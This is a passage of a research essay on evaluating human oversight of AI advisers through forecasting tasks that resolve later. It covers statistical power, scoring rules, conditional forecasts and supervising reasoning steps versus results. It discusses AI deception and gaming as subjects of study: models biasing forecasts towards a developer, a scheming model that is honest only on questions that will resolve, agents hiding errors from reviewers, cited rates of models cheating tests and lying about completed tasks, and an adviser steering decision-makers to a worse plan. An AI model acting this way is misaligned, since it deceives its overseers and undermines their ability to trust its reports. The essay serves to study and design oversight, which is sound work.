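| 2 points | 0.0004 | 19,600 | 7,056 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,136 | 1,129 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 784 | 282 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 | 71 |

Most forecasting studies are much smaller. With 100 near-even questions, a study would detect the ten-point error only about 17% of the time. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that the worse forecaster would score better 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York by 0.002 over 64 matches, and attributes the win to luck because a convincing margin would have been about 0.02.

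Simulations give similar results when the true chances vary. In Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of contests with 50 questions. One reader asked whether a difference that 100 questions can't reveal is worth worrying about. The author replied that being consistently off by ten points does matter. It can matter to an overseer, for instance, if the error makes a 15% risk of an accident look like 5%.

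Chance causes more trouble when researchers compare many forecasters and pick the winner. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate forecasters' probabilities were more scattered, and a few of them scored higher because their errors happened to be towards what occurred.

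The effect was weaker when even the best forecasters made sizeable errors. Aldous also assumed that forecasters err independently, but people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. Still, researchers who try twenty ways of helping overseers and keep the one that scores best should test it again on new questions.

### Correlated questions

The figure of 784 holds only if the questions are independent, and sets of forecasting questions rarely are. In 2024, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox by the end of the year. Many of the answers depended on how widely the strain spread, so the 15 questions contain more information than one question but much less than 15 independent ones.

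Metaculus dealt with this by giving related questions less weight. In a group of *N* logically related questions, each gets a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so a group of three counts as 1.5 questions and a group of 15 would count as 3.75. Metaculus acknowledges that the formula is a judgment call. When it applied the weights partway through the season, one bot with more than 100 forecasts fell from 18th place to 36th.

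Statisticians can also calculate the effect directly. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, a study needs

784 × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.2, that is about 2,200. Miller measured how much this matters on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that the true margin of error was about three times what a calculation assuming independence gave. Correlation that strong in a forecasting study would raise the requirement to about 7,300 questions.

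Recruiting more overseers doesn't solve the problem, because everyone who answers a question is scored against the same outcome. The 2023 trial of well-prompted and overconfident assistants had 991 participants but only six questions. Its large sample shows fairly precisely how the assistants affected forecasts of those six quantities, but very little about forecasts in general, which is why one question about Bitcoin could change the results so much. Asking a model the same question many times and averaging its answers has the same limitation, because this averages out the randomness in the answers but not in the event.

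### Getting more from each question

Researchers can reduce the number of questions they need in several ways, and using the same questions in every condition usually helps most. The term *p*(1 − *p*) cancels when two forecasts of the same event are compared by subtracting their scores. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) uses this to estimate the true difference in accuracy between two forecasters from their scores, even though nobody learns the true chances. It compares US National Weather Service forecasts for Queens, New York, made one to seven days ahead.

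Suppose the true chances in a study are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and one group of overseers is perfect while the other errs by ten percentage points. If both groups answer the same questions, about 520 questions are enough to detect the difference. If the groups answer different questions, each needs more than 6,000, because one group may get easier questions or luckier outcomes. The reduction from sharing questions depends on how closely the two groups' scores are correlated. It is much smaller at a correlation of 0.5, which Miller assumes in a worked example with two language models.

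Questions with answers closer to certain also help, as the last column of the table shows, but only up to a point, because errors in forecasts of very rare events are tiny in absolute terms. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examined how well the Brier score can separate forecasts of events with a one-in-a-thousand chance, using between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. By the formula above, distinguishing a forecast of 0.2% from a true chance of 0.1% would take about 31,000 cases. The study recommends checking before the data arrive whether a score could distinguish the forecasts, and this check would be useful in oversight experiments too.

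Wrong resolutions also distort comparisons more when questions are near-certain. Suppose an event has a true chance of 99%, and one overseer says 99% while another says 89%. A correct "yes" favours the first overseer by 0.012, but an incorrect "no" favours the second by 0.188. One wrong resolution therefore cancels the evidence from about sixteen correct ones. In the expert check of FutureSearch's automatic resolver, two of the 100 questions were resolved "yes" when the answer was "no", or the reverse.

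Mixing close calls with rare events creates a different problem, because the average Brier score mostly reflects the close calls. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions have a 50% chance of resolving yes and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on every close call scores 0.25 on the close calls and 0.125 overall. Another who answers 5% on every rare-event question but scores 0.15 on the close calls gets about 0.10 overall, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. If the rare events are the dangerous ones, this ranking favors the wrong overseer. Reporting separate scores for the two kinds of question avoids the problem.

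A numeric outcome carries more information than a yes or no. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) report in *Prediction Without Markets* that final margins in American football typically differ from the betting market's prediction by 13.3 points. A forecaster who overrates the home team by 3.4 points will give it about a 60% chance in an even match. Detecting that error takes the usual 784 games using wins and losses, but only about 490 using margins. Splitting a numeric question into several yes-or-no ones, such as whether growth will exceed 2% and whether it will exceed 4%, recovers some of this information, but researchers then have to allow for the correlation between the answers.

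Scoring forecasts against a good crowd forecast instead of the outcome removes all the luck in the outcome. In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study with 894 participants, measures based on other people's forecasts identified skilled forecasters more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. This works as long as the crowd is more accurate than the people being scored. If a model were better than the crowd, the crowd's errors would lower the model's score, as they do in reciprocal scoring.

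### How much room is there above the best people?

The size of the errors a test must detect depends partly on how much more accurate than people a forecaster can be. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy, even a perfect machine's forecasts would differ only slightly from theirs.

Goel and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that two or three facts can predict outcomes nearly as well as everything traders know. They compared betting markets with very simple statistical models on thousands of football and baseball games and 97 films. The football model used only home-field advantage and each team's record over its last 16 games, and its typical error in predicting the final margin was 3% larger than the market's. The film model used the number of screens and web searches, and its typical error in predicting opening revenue (on a logarithmic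 scale) was 6% larger than the market's.

The Las Vegas market's lead over the simple model remained small even in games between winning and losing teams, where the market's error was 13.2 points and the model's was 13.5. This suggests that the lead isn't small merely because leagues try to arrange even matches, which are hard to predict. The film results support the same conclusion, since film studios have no reason to keep outcomes uncertain.

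A market that barely beats a simple model may still be far from the limit. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) points out that poor predictions may come from a lack of skill or data, which more effort could fix, or from a limit that even perfect predictions can't pass. Both can produce the same scores. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) adds that error is irreducible only relative to a particular set of information. A player's secret injury, for example, causes error that the public can't avoid but the team doctor can. So the *p* in the formulas above depends on what the forecaster knows and is not a fixed property of the event. An AI system that reads more documents than any person could may have a smaller irreducible error term than people do.

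Reeves has argued that AI forecasters may have little room left to improve. Scott Alexander responded in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He puts about a 70% chance on AI continuing to improve until it is far beyond the best people. In the football data, the market beat the simple model by 0.4 points, half the 0.8 points gained from knowing how good the two teams were. Alexander takes this as a sign that an advance can look tiny on such a scale and still matter.

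World events also seem more predictable than sport. Alexander estimates that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the football market. Some of that difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The difference shows that Goel and colleagues' figures don't set a limit for geopolitical forecasting, but not how much anyone could improve on the professionals.

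Alexander estimates that room on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the world's best team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. Three comparisons, or "anchors", give scores at which AI might stop improving. For events that happen after a prediction market puts them at 50%, the last column gives the average probability that an AI with that score would have assigned.

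| Assumed size of AI's lead over the best people | AI's final score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| The market's lead over a simple model in Goel and colleagues' data | 56 | 54% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| The lead of chess engines over human champions | 85 | 62% |

The implied gain is 4 to 12 percentage points. All three anchors are highly speculative. Alexander describes some of the reference scores as napkin maths that relied increasingly on AI, and he takes Samotsvety's record from a page that is also an advertisement. The chess anchor is the weakest. Engines can give a human champion a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three and converts into three times the gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus's professionals. But chess involves no chance or hidden information, so an engine's lead there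 is little evidence of how well AI could forecast events that depend on both. The range isn't a confidence interval, and Alexander acknowledges that the true gain could be completely different.

### When a better forecaster looks almost the same

A gain of four points sounds smaller than it is, because it is an average over many larger disagreements. Suppose that whenever the market says 50%, the AI says either 64% or 36%, and is perfectly calibrated. It then gives the actual outcome an average probability of

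0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54,

which matches the lowest anchor. So this AI disagrees with the market by 14 points every time and is right to do so. Someone who relied on it to make decisions could benefit a great deal.

The AI's average Brier score would be about 0.23, only slightly better than the market's 0.25. Over 100 independent questions, the market would still score better about 7% of the time, and the difference would be statistically significant only about 31% of the time. Raising that to the usual target of 80% would take about 370 questions, or about 100 for the highest anchor, where the AI would say roughly 75% or 25%. These are also favourable cases, since a market already at 95% leaves far less room to improve.

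An overseer's mistakes are even harder to detect. An overseer might accept the 64%-or-36% forecasts nine times out of ten and wrongly change the tenth back to 50%. Each change makes the expected score worse by 0.02, but it improves the actual score 36% of the time. Researchers would need about 370 such changes to detect the harm reliably, or about 3,700 questions in all. With only 100 questions, they would see about ten such changes and could easily conclude that the overseer was helping.

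The same arithmetic applies to a model with a slight bias. If the model shifts its forecasts of near-even events by five points towards whatever answers favour its developer, each shift worsens its score by 0.0025 on average, and detecting the bias by comparing its scores with an honest model's would take more than 3,000 questions. If all the shifts are towards "yes", a calibration check, which compares the 55% forecasts with how often the events happen, would reveal the bias in about 780 questions. But if half the shifts are towards "yes" and half towards "no", they can cancel out in an overall comparison, and researchers would have to guess which answers the developer prefers before they could look for the pattern.

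Researchers can run a test with far fewer resolved questions if they plant large errors. If an adviser is off by 30 points on near-even questions, fewer than 90 of them are enough to reveal the error, so a study of ordinary size can measure whether overseers follow the adviser. Testing whether the same overseers would also notice a five-point error would take thousands of resolved forecasts.

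## Whether supervising forecasts resembles supervising superhuman judgment

Researchers built most delayed-resolution tasks to measure forecasting or scientific skill, not oversight, so the eight cases differ in how closely they match an overseer's job.

| Case | Who could know the answer | Wait | Role of chance | Did an overseer judge with help? | Did anyone mislead the overseer on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
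| Protein structures | The laboratory, if it had finished | Months | Small | No | No |
| Replication markets | Nobody | Months to years | Moderate | Only from other traders | No |
| People with an AI adviser | Nobody | Weeks to months | Large | Yes | Yes, in two trials |
| Live tournaments | Nobody | Days to ten years | Large | No | No |
| Backtests | Anyone who had followed the news | None | Large | No | No |
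| Consistency checks | Nobody has to | None | None | No | No |
| Forecasts for 2100 | Nobody | Up to 78 years | Large | Only from teammates | No |
| Unpublished research | The researchers, once they had run the experiment | None to months | Small to moderate | Yes, in one study | No |

The overseer had an AI adviser in only two of the cases, and researchers set up the adviser to give bad advice in only one of those. Better designs could fill these gaps. It is less clear whether even a well-designed test would be good evidence about the situation that worries safety researchers, in which people supervise a model whose judgment is better than theirs on questions where no outcome may ever show who was right.

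### The case for a close resemblance

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and began collecting their predictions to see which came true. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes this as a test of judgment more than of forecasting, since experts are good at justifying themselves plausibly whether or not they are right. Harford thinks language models are good at this too, and recommends testing them the same way, by asking them questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

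Forecasts are scored against what later happens, whereas in sandwiching expert judgment sets the ceiling. An overseer who rightly sides with a model against the specialists can therefore outscore them. The test's designers also cannot tune their method to the answers, because these are not yet known.

Overseers of forecasts also have to weigh arguments they can't check. Someone who can't read Amharic could not have verified what Preseen's bot found in Ethiopian election documents, and would have had to decide how much to trust it. A person supervising a superhuman researcher would face the same problem most of the time.

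The most important safety judgments may be forecasts. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make their successors safe. The plan's end product is a calibrated probability that the next model isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. To estimate this, someone must combine many pieces of evidence, some outside their expertise and some resting on the same assumptions. Forecasters do this too, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that safety researchers could borrow forecasters' techniques.

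### Judgments with no safe feedback

An election forecast can be checked on a known date, and a wrong one usually harms nobody. According to Bowkis and colleagues, safety judgments differ in both respects. Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to judge it from indirect evidence such as honesty tests.

In most fields, later work corrects bad judgments. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Believing in it for a few more decades did little damage. But if a company wrongly judges a model safe and releases it, the correction may come too late to prevent harm.

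Waiting may not produce an answer anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and a scheming model has a 20% chance of giving itself away in its first year. If the year passes quietly, the chance that the model is scheming falls only to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%.

A quiet year would hardly help anyone to decide which of two overseers had judged the model better.

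Mistakes can also build on each other when AI systems are used to supervise their successors, whereas a tournament forecaster who gets one question wrong can start afresh on the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents supplies the evidence that the next is safe. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being correct, all ten assessments in a chain would be correct only about 60% of the time.

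However, a test doesn't need to share every feature of the job it prepares people for. Researchers can use known outcomes to choose an oversight method, then apply it to questions whose outcomes won't be known. Overseers in a delayed-resolution study already work under roughly similar conditions, because they get no feedback until long after they commit to a judgment. Researchers could also include some safety questions that resolve quickly and harmlessly, such as whether an outside team will find a way around a model's safeguards within three months.

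This reply depends on the model behaving the same way whether or not a question will resolve. Random checks gave replication forecasters the same incentive on every claim because nobody knew which ones a laboratory would test. A capable model can probably tell that an interest-rate forecast will resolve and that a verdict on its successor's hidden goals won't. If it were inclined to deceive, it could forecast interest rates honestly and still mislead people about its successor, and its excellent record would make the deception more effective.

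### Long documents can hide errors

Someone who supervises a forecaster has one number to accept or change, while a research project contains hundreds of decisions, and a single bad one can undermine the conclusion. If a report depends on 40 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the report has about a 67% chance of being sound.

Reviewers may also be looking for the wrong mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which tips off the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check. Training on human approval worsens the problem, because it discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Models also misreport their own work. According to developers' figures from earlier in 2026, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude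 Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples.

But overseers can also judge the reasons given for a forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) points out that two models can give similar probabilities while reasoning very differently. The study used a language model to grade the reasoning behind forecasts on five points, including the choice of sources and whether the probability followed from the argument. As a check, people graded 170 of the forecasts on the same points. An oversight test could have people judge the research behind a forecast before they see its probability.

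Reading forecasters' explanations may not help overseers much. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used language models to score explanations written in forecasting tournaments. The scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, accounting for about 4% of the variation. They were better at flagging weak forecasters than at finding the best ones. If human readers are no better, overseers can expect to catch some bad work by reading explanations, but not to recognise the best.

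Researchers can also turn a long document into many forecasts. For example, a plan for testing a safety method implies that the training run will finish, that a measure will improve by a certain amount and that a second team will get the same result. An overseer can give a probability for each, and all of them resolve. This would expose errors that affect a measurement, but it would miss a wrong interpretation of correct measurements.

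Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar for a body of research too large for anyone to read. One agent condenses it into a few new pieces of work, and a second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from these alone. The first agent is scored on how accurate those predictions are. People would then have far less to review. But this scoring rewards the first agent for preserving the original conclusions even when they are wrong, so the highest-scoring summary will repeat a mistake that a hundred papers share.

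### Accuracy and persuasion

Tournament bots are built to give accurate probabilities, and the quality of their explanations doesn't affect their scores. Training a model on people's approval, by contrast, rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are. Sudhir and colleagues measure oversight by comparing true and false arguments. A set of honest forecasts contains no deception, so it can't be used for this comparison.

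Researchers can introduce deception by assigning a model to the wrong side, as Liu and colleagues did when they had Claude argue against the trend. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an equivalent for research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. In both exercises, the model is instructed to mislead. A model trained for months on overseers' reactions might learn, without any instruction, which mistakes those particular people overlook.

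Forecasting questions would be a good way to study training that rewards an adviser only for how far it moves overseers towards its answers, because researchers could use the outcomes to measure how the overseers' accuracy changed. Suppose the adviser is right 70% of the time both before and after training, but the overseers' confidence in its answers rises from 70% to 85%. Their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.2325. About 290 independent questions would be enough to detect this change reliably. Expert graders might miss it if the adviser knew more than they did.

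Rewarding accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty either, at least when forecasters compete. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that forecasters scored relative to others gain when the others do worse, so they have a reason to withhold information or even spread falsehoods. At the time, only one of Metaculus's ten leading forecasters commented on more than about a fifth of the questions they answered.

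Sempere and Lawsen also describe an apparently fake poll from 2017 that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before ending the day at 70. A political scientist suspected that the pollster wanted to move the market, though mainly to cause mischief, and the pollster denied having been set up for that purpose. If AI agents compete for money and can publish what they like, some may mislead each other without any researcher asking them to.

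### The option nobody chose

An overseer usually has to choose between actions, so a forecast of what will happen is less useful than forecasts of what would happen under each option. Once a company has picked one of two safety plans, the forecast for the other never resolves, so even large errors about rejected plans would not show up in a model's track record.

Even accurate conditional forecasts can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose half of a company's AI projects are risky and half are safe, and an outside audit makes an accident less likely in both kinds.

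| Type of project | Chance of an accident without an audit | Chance with an audit | Share that get an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10% | 8% | 90% |
| Safe | 2% | 1% | 10% |

Most audited projects are risky, so the chance of an accident given an audit is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 1% = 7.3%. Without an audit it is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. Both forecasts are correct, but an overseer who reads the difference between them as the effect of auditing would cancel the audits and make accidents more common. The overseer needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen to the same projects with and without an audit.

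Alexander describes getting closer to a causal forecast by making the conditions more specific until they include every factor that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but easily manageable for an AI system. At least one company already tries something like this, though no study has shown how well it works. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on ordinary conditional forecasts than on standard questions. Researchers Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement.

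To check a causal forecast, researchers need a world they can run more than once. In 2017 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, proposed having people forecast events in computer-played games of Civilization and scoring the forecasts by rerunning the games. The institute's tests with the strategy game Freeciv follow that idea. In a first version, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) paused a game at turn 60 and made a single change, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. Forecasters saw a report on the state of the game and predicted what would follow. The researchers then played out both the original and the altered game, so the outcome of each was known.

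*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) does this more fully, replaying each saved game 1,000 times with different random events. If a city falls in 300 of the replays, its true chance of falling is about 30%, and a forecaster who says 40% gets a penalty of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01 whatever happens in any one game. This nearly eliminates the effect of chance on the score. If each forecast were scored against a single outcome, it would take hundreds of questions to detect an error of that size.

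Lee and colleagues asked 24 models for forecasts about Freeciv games, then told them something that would happen later in the game and asked again. When the new fact should have moved the forecast by more than five points, models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved it by the wrong amount, so the revised forecasts were no more accurate on average than the originals. No model beat a rule that ignored the new fact and used the average from other games. Most models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so these results probably understate what they can do.

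The Freeciv questions in that test were conditional, not causal. The researchers tested causal forecasts with a simulated epidemic in which 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better.

Games are simpler than the real world, and their rules are probably in the models' training data. Forecasters also see only a summary of the game, so some of their errors may be unavoidable. But there is some evidence that weaknesses in games carry over to the real world. In Freeciv, models underestimated how high numbers could go. About 56% of results 150 turns ahead exceeded the level that the models had given a 25% chance of being exceeded. On historical American measles data, the figure for forecasts 20 weeks ahead was 82%. Rankings of models in the simulations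 correlated at 0.90 with those in Metaculus's FutureEval but at only 0.37 with those in ForecastBench. Much of any agreement may reflect general ability.

A replayable game could also test overseers. A person would choose between two strategies for a civilisation after hearing an AI adviser, and the researchers would replay both strategies to see how much the choice gained or lost. They could measure the harm from bad advice directly, even when the overseer rejected the better option. In a pilot for the first version, ten people answered questions from the same reports as the models. Their combined forecasts were hardly better than giving each possible answer equal probability, so overseers would need some training in the game first.

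### Forecasts that change what they predict

In an experiment, an overseer's forecast of next month's inflation has no effect on inflation, but real forecasts often affect the events they describe. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an Ebola outbreak, in which different forecasts would provoke different responses, so the forecast that saves the most lives may not be the most accurate.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that orders social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a large Covid-19 wave above 50%. In this simplified case, distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Any forecast above 50% is therefore followed by no wave,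 and any other forecast is followed by a wave, so every number is wrong. A forecaster can still accurately predict that the wave will come if the government does nothing and that it won't if the government acts, because publishing these conditional forecasts doesn't make either of them false.

Scoring conditional forecasts can give the forecaster a reason to lie, however. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains the problem with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. An adviser knows that plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%. The decision-maker follows whichever plan the adviser rates higher, and the adviser then gets a logarithmic score on that plan alone, with lower scores better. Honest forecasts lead to plan A and an expected score of 0.69. If the adviser falsely gives A a 20% chance, the decision-maker follows B, and the adviser's honest forecast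 for B has an expected score of

−0.25 ln 0.25 − 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ 0.56.

The adviser gains by steering people to the worse plan, because that plan's failure is easier to predict and nobody tests the lie about plan A. So the usual contrast between accurate forecasters and persuasive advisers no longer holds once people act on the forecasts. Developers wouldn't have to intend this behaviour, which Hudson notes could also emerge if they kept selecting the models with the best scores.

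Hudson proposes using two advisers and giving each its own score minus the other's. Making the outcome more predictable then raises both scores equally, so neither adviser gains from it. If one adviser gives plan A a 20% chance of success and the other honestly gives it 50%, a decision-maker who relies on the more optimistic forecast chooses A, and the dishonest adviser loses by about 0.22 on average. Two copies of one model can't improve their combined score by colluding, since the total is always zero. Hudson proves that the decision-maker then chooses the best plan, but the main proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. The experiments used only a toy environment.

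Badly designed scores can distort forecasts even when the forecasts affect nothing. Sempere and Lawsen found such a flaw in the rule that Good Judgment Open used in 2021, which multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's life for which they had a forecast in place. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, the question closes at once, and those two weeks count as its whole life. If it doesn't, they count as only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says *p* for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards can expect a score of

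0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²,

which is lowest at *p* ≈ 0.74. Someone who believed 10% did best by saying 74%. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and that its superforecasters used a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

Prizes for the top few places also distort forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests with five questions and 30 ordinary entrants. A perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. Studies that pay only the most accurate overseers give participants the same incentive to distort their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets.

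Researchers can avoid most of these problems by keeping forecasts private, choosing events that no participant can influence and paying for scores instead of ranks. But private forecasts don't affect which outcomes people see, whereas an overseer's verdicts do. If the overseer rejects every model that looks dangerous, nobody finds out which rejections were mistakes. Hudson cites a result by Chen and colleagues that a decision-maker can get accurate conditional forecasts by giving every option some chance of being picked. A company could do this with research proposals by occasionally funding one that the overseer rejected, but randomly releasing a model that the overseer thinks might be dangerous would be hard to justify.

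### Supervising steps instead of results

All these tests use results to check whether a judgment was good. Ought, the research organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, argued in 2022 that developers should instead train AI systems by supervising the steps of their reasoning. People often trust that something will work before they see the result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and how they fitted together, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space.

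Ought wanted AI systems to earn trust in this way. For example, a system asked whether iron supplements would help a particular person might clarify the question, search for papers, check each one for relevance and bias, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People can demonstrate and correct each step without knowing whether the supplements will work.

One reason to supervise a system's steps rather than its results is that this could work where results arrive too late or never, as with forecasts decades ahead, government policy and AI safety research. Otherwise AI may improve fastest at tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos, and lag where good judgment matters most. Another reason is the danger Cotra described, that a capable system could tamper with the measurement. Ought also worried about lock-in. Once developers have a working system, they can almost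 always improve its score on any one measure by training the whole system on results, but its parts then lose their separate meanings. Ought hoped that a system built from understandable steps would reject such changes to itself, but one reader doubted this because its operators would face strong pressure to improve the results.

Developers have since relied heavily on supervising results. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes rewards for correct final answers as typical in mathematics and other tasks where answers are easy to verify, because these rewards are reliable and take little effort to produce. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which supervising the steps worked better in mathematics than supervising only the results, so neither approach has been consistently better.

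Rewarding models for results can also lead them to drop the reasoning that an overseer would want to check. When Mule and colleagues trained models to predict which research ideas would succeed, one version stopped giving reasons for its answers partway through training. Versions that had first learned from written examples of reasoning kept producing coherent explanations and were about 71% accurate.

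Human forecasters have been more accurate when held accountable for their results than for their methods. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports on a ten-month tournament in 2014 and 2015 in which people were randomly assigned to be judged on their accuracy, their methods or both. On the older Brier scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the groups' average forecasts scored 0.28, 0.33 and 0.30 respectively over 135 questions. The gap grew over time, but people judged on their methods were better at sharing knowledge that improved others' forecasts.

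This is only limited evidence against Ought's view. Half of each person's score for methods came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations, and half from measures of activity, such as how often the person updated their forecasts and how many links they included. Nobody checked each step of the reasoning. Everyone also learned how the questions had resolved, so the experiment didn't cover the case Ought cares about most, where no results are available.

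Developers could use delayed outcomes to test Ought's approach with a version of the comparison Cotra suggested for stock-picking models. They would train one forecaster only on people's judgments of its reasoning steps and another only on resolved questions, then see whether the first predicts new events about as accurately as the second. They would not train either model on the outcomes of those events. Comparing horizons of a week, a month and a year would make the test more informative, because a method that loses little accuracy as the horizon grows is a better candidate for questions about 2060 than one that is more accurate at first but gets worse quickly.

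The separation between testing and training weakens each time developers use the outcomes to choose a method. Picking the best of 16 ways to supervise reasoning reveals at most four bits of information about the outcomes (log₂ 16 = 4), far less than training on tens of thousands of resolved questions does. But a company that repeats the selection every month is slowly training on outcomes, so Hudson's warning about selecting for good scores applies. Developers could limit this by testing rarely and using each set of questions once.

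Outcomes can also reveal mistakes that checking the steps would miss. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that breaking a hard judgment into parts is enough, because experts will still disagree about some parts, and current oversight methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Suppose a model gives a new drug a 95% chance of approval because three trials succeeded. An overseer checks each trial and finds it sound, but all three relied on the same faulty blood test, so 95% is far too high. A single rejection by the regulator could be bad luck, but if only 70% of the drugs that the model rates at 95% win approval, something is wrong with how it combines the evidence.
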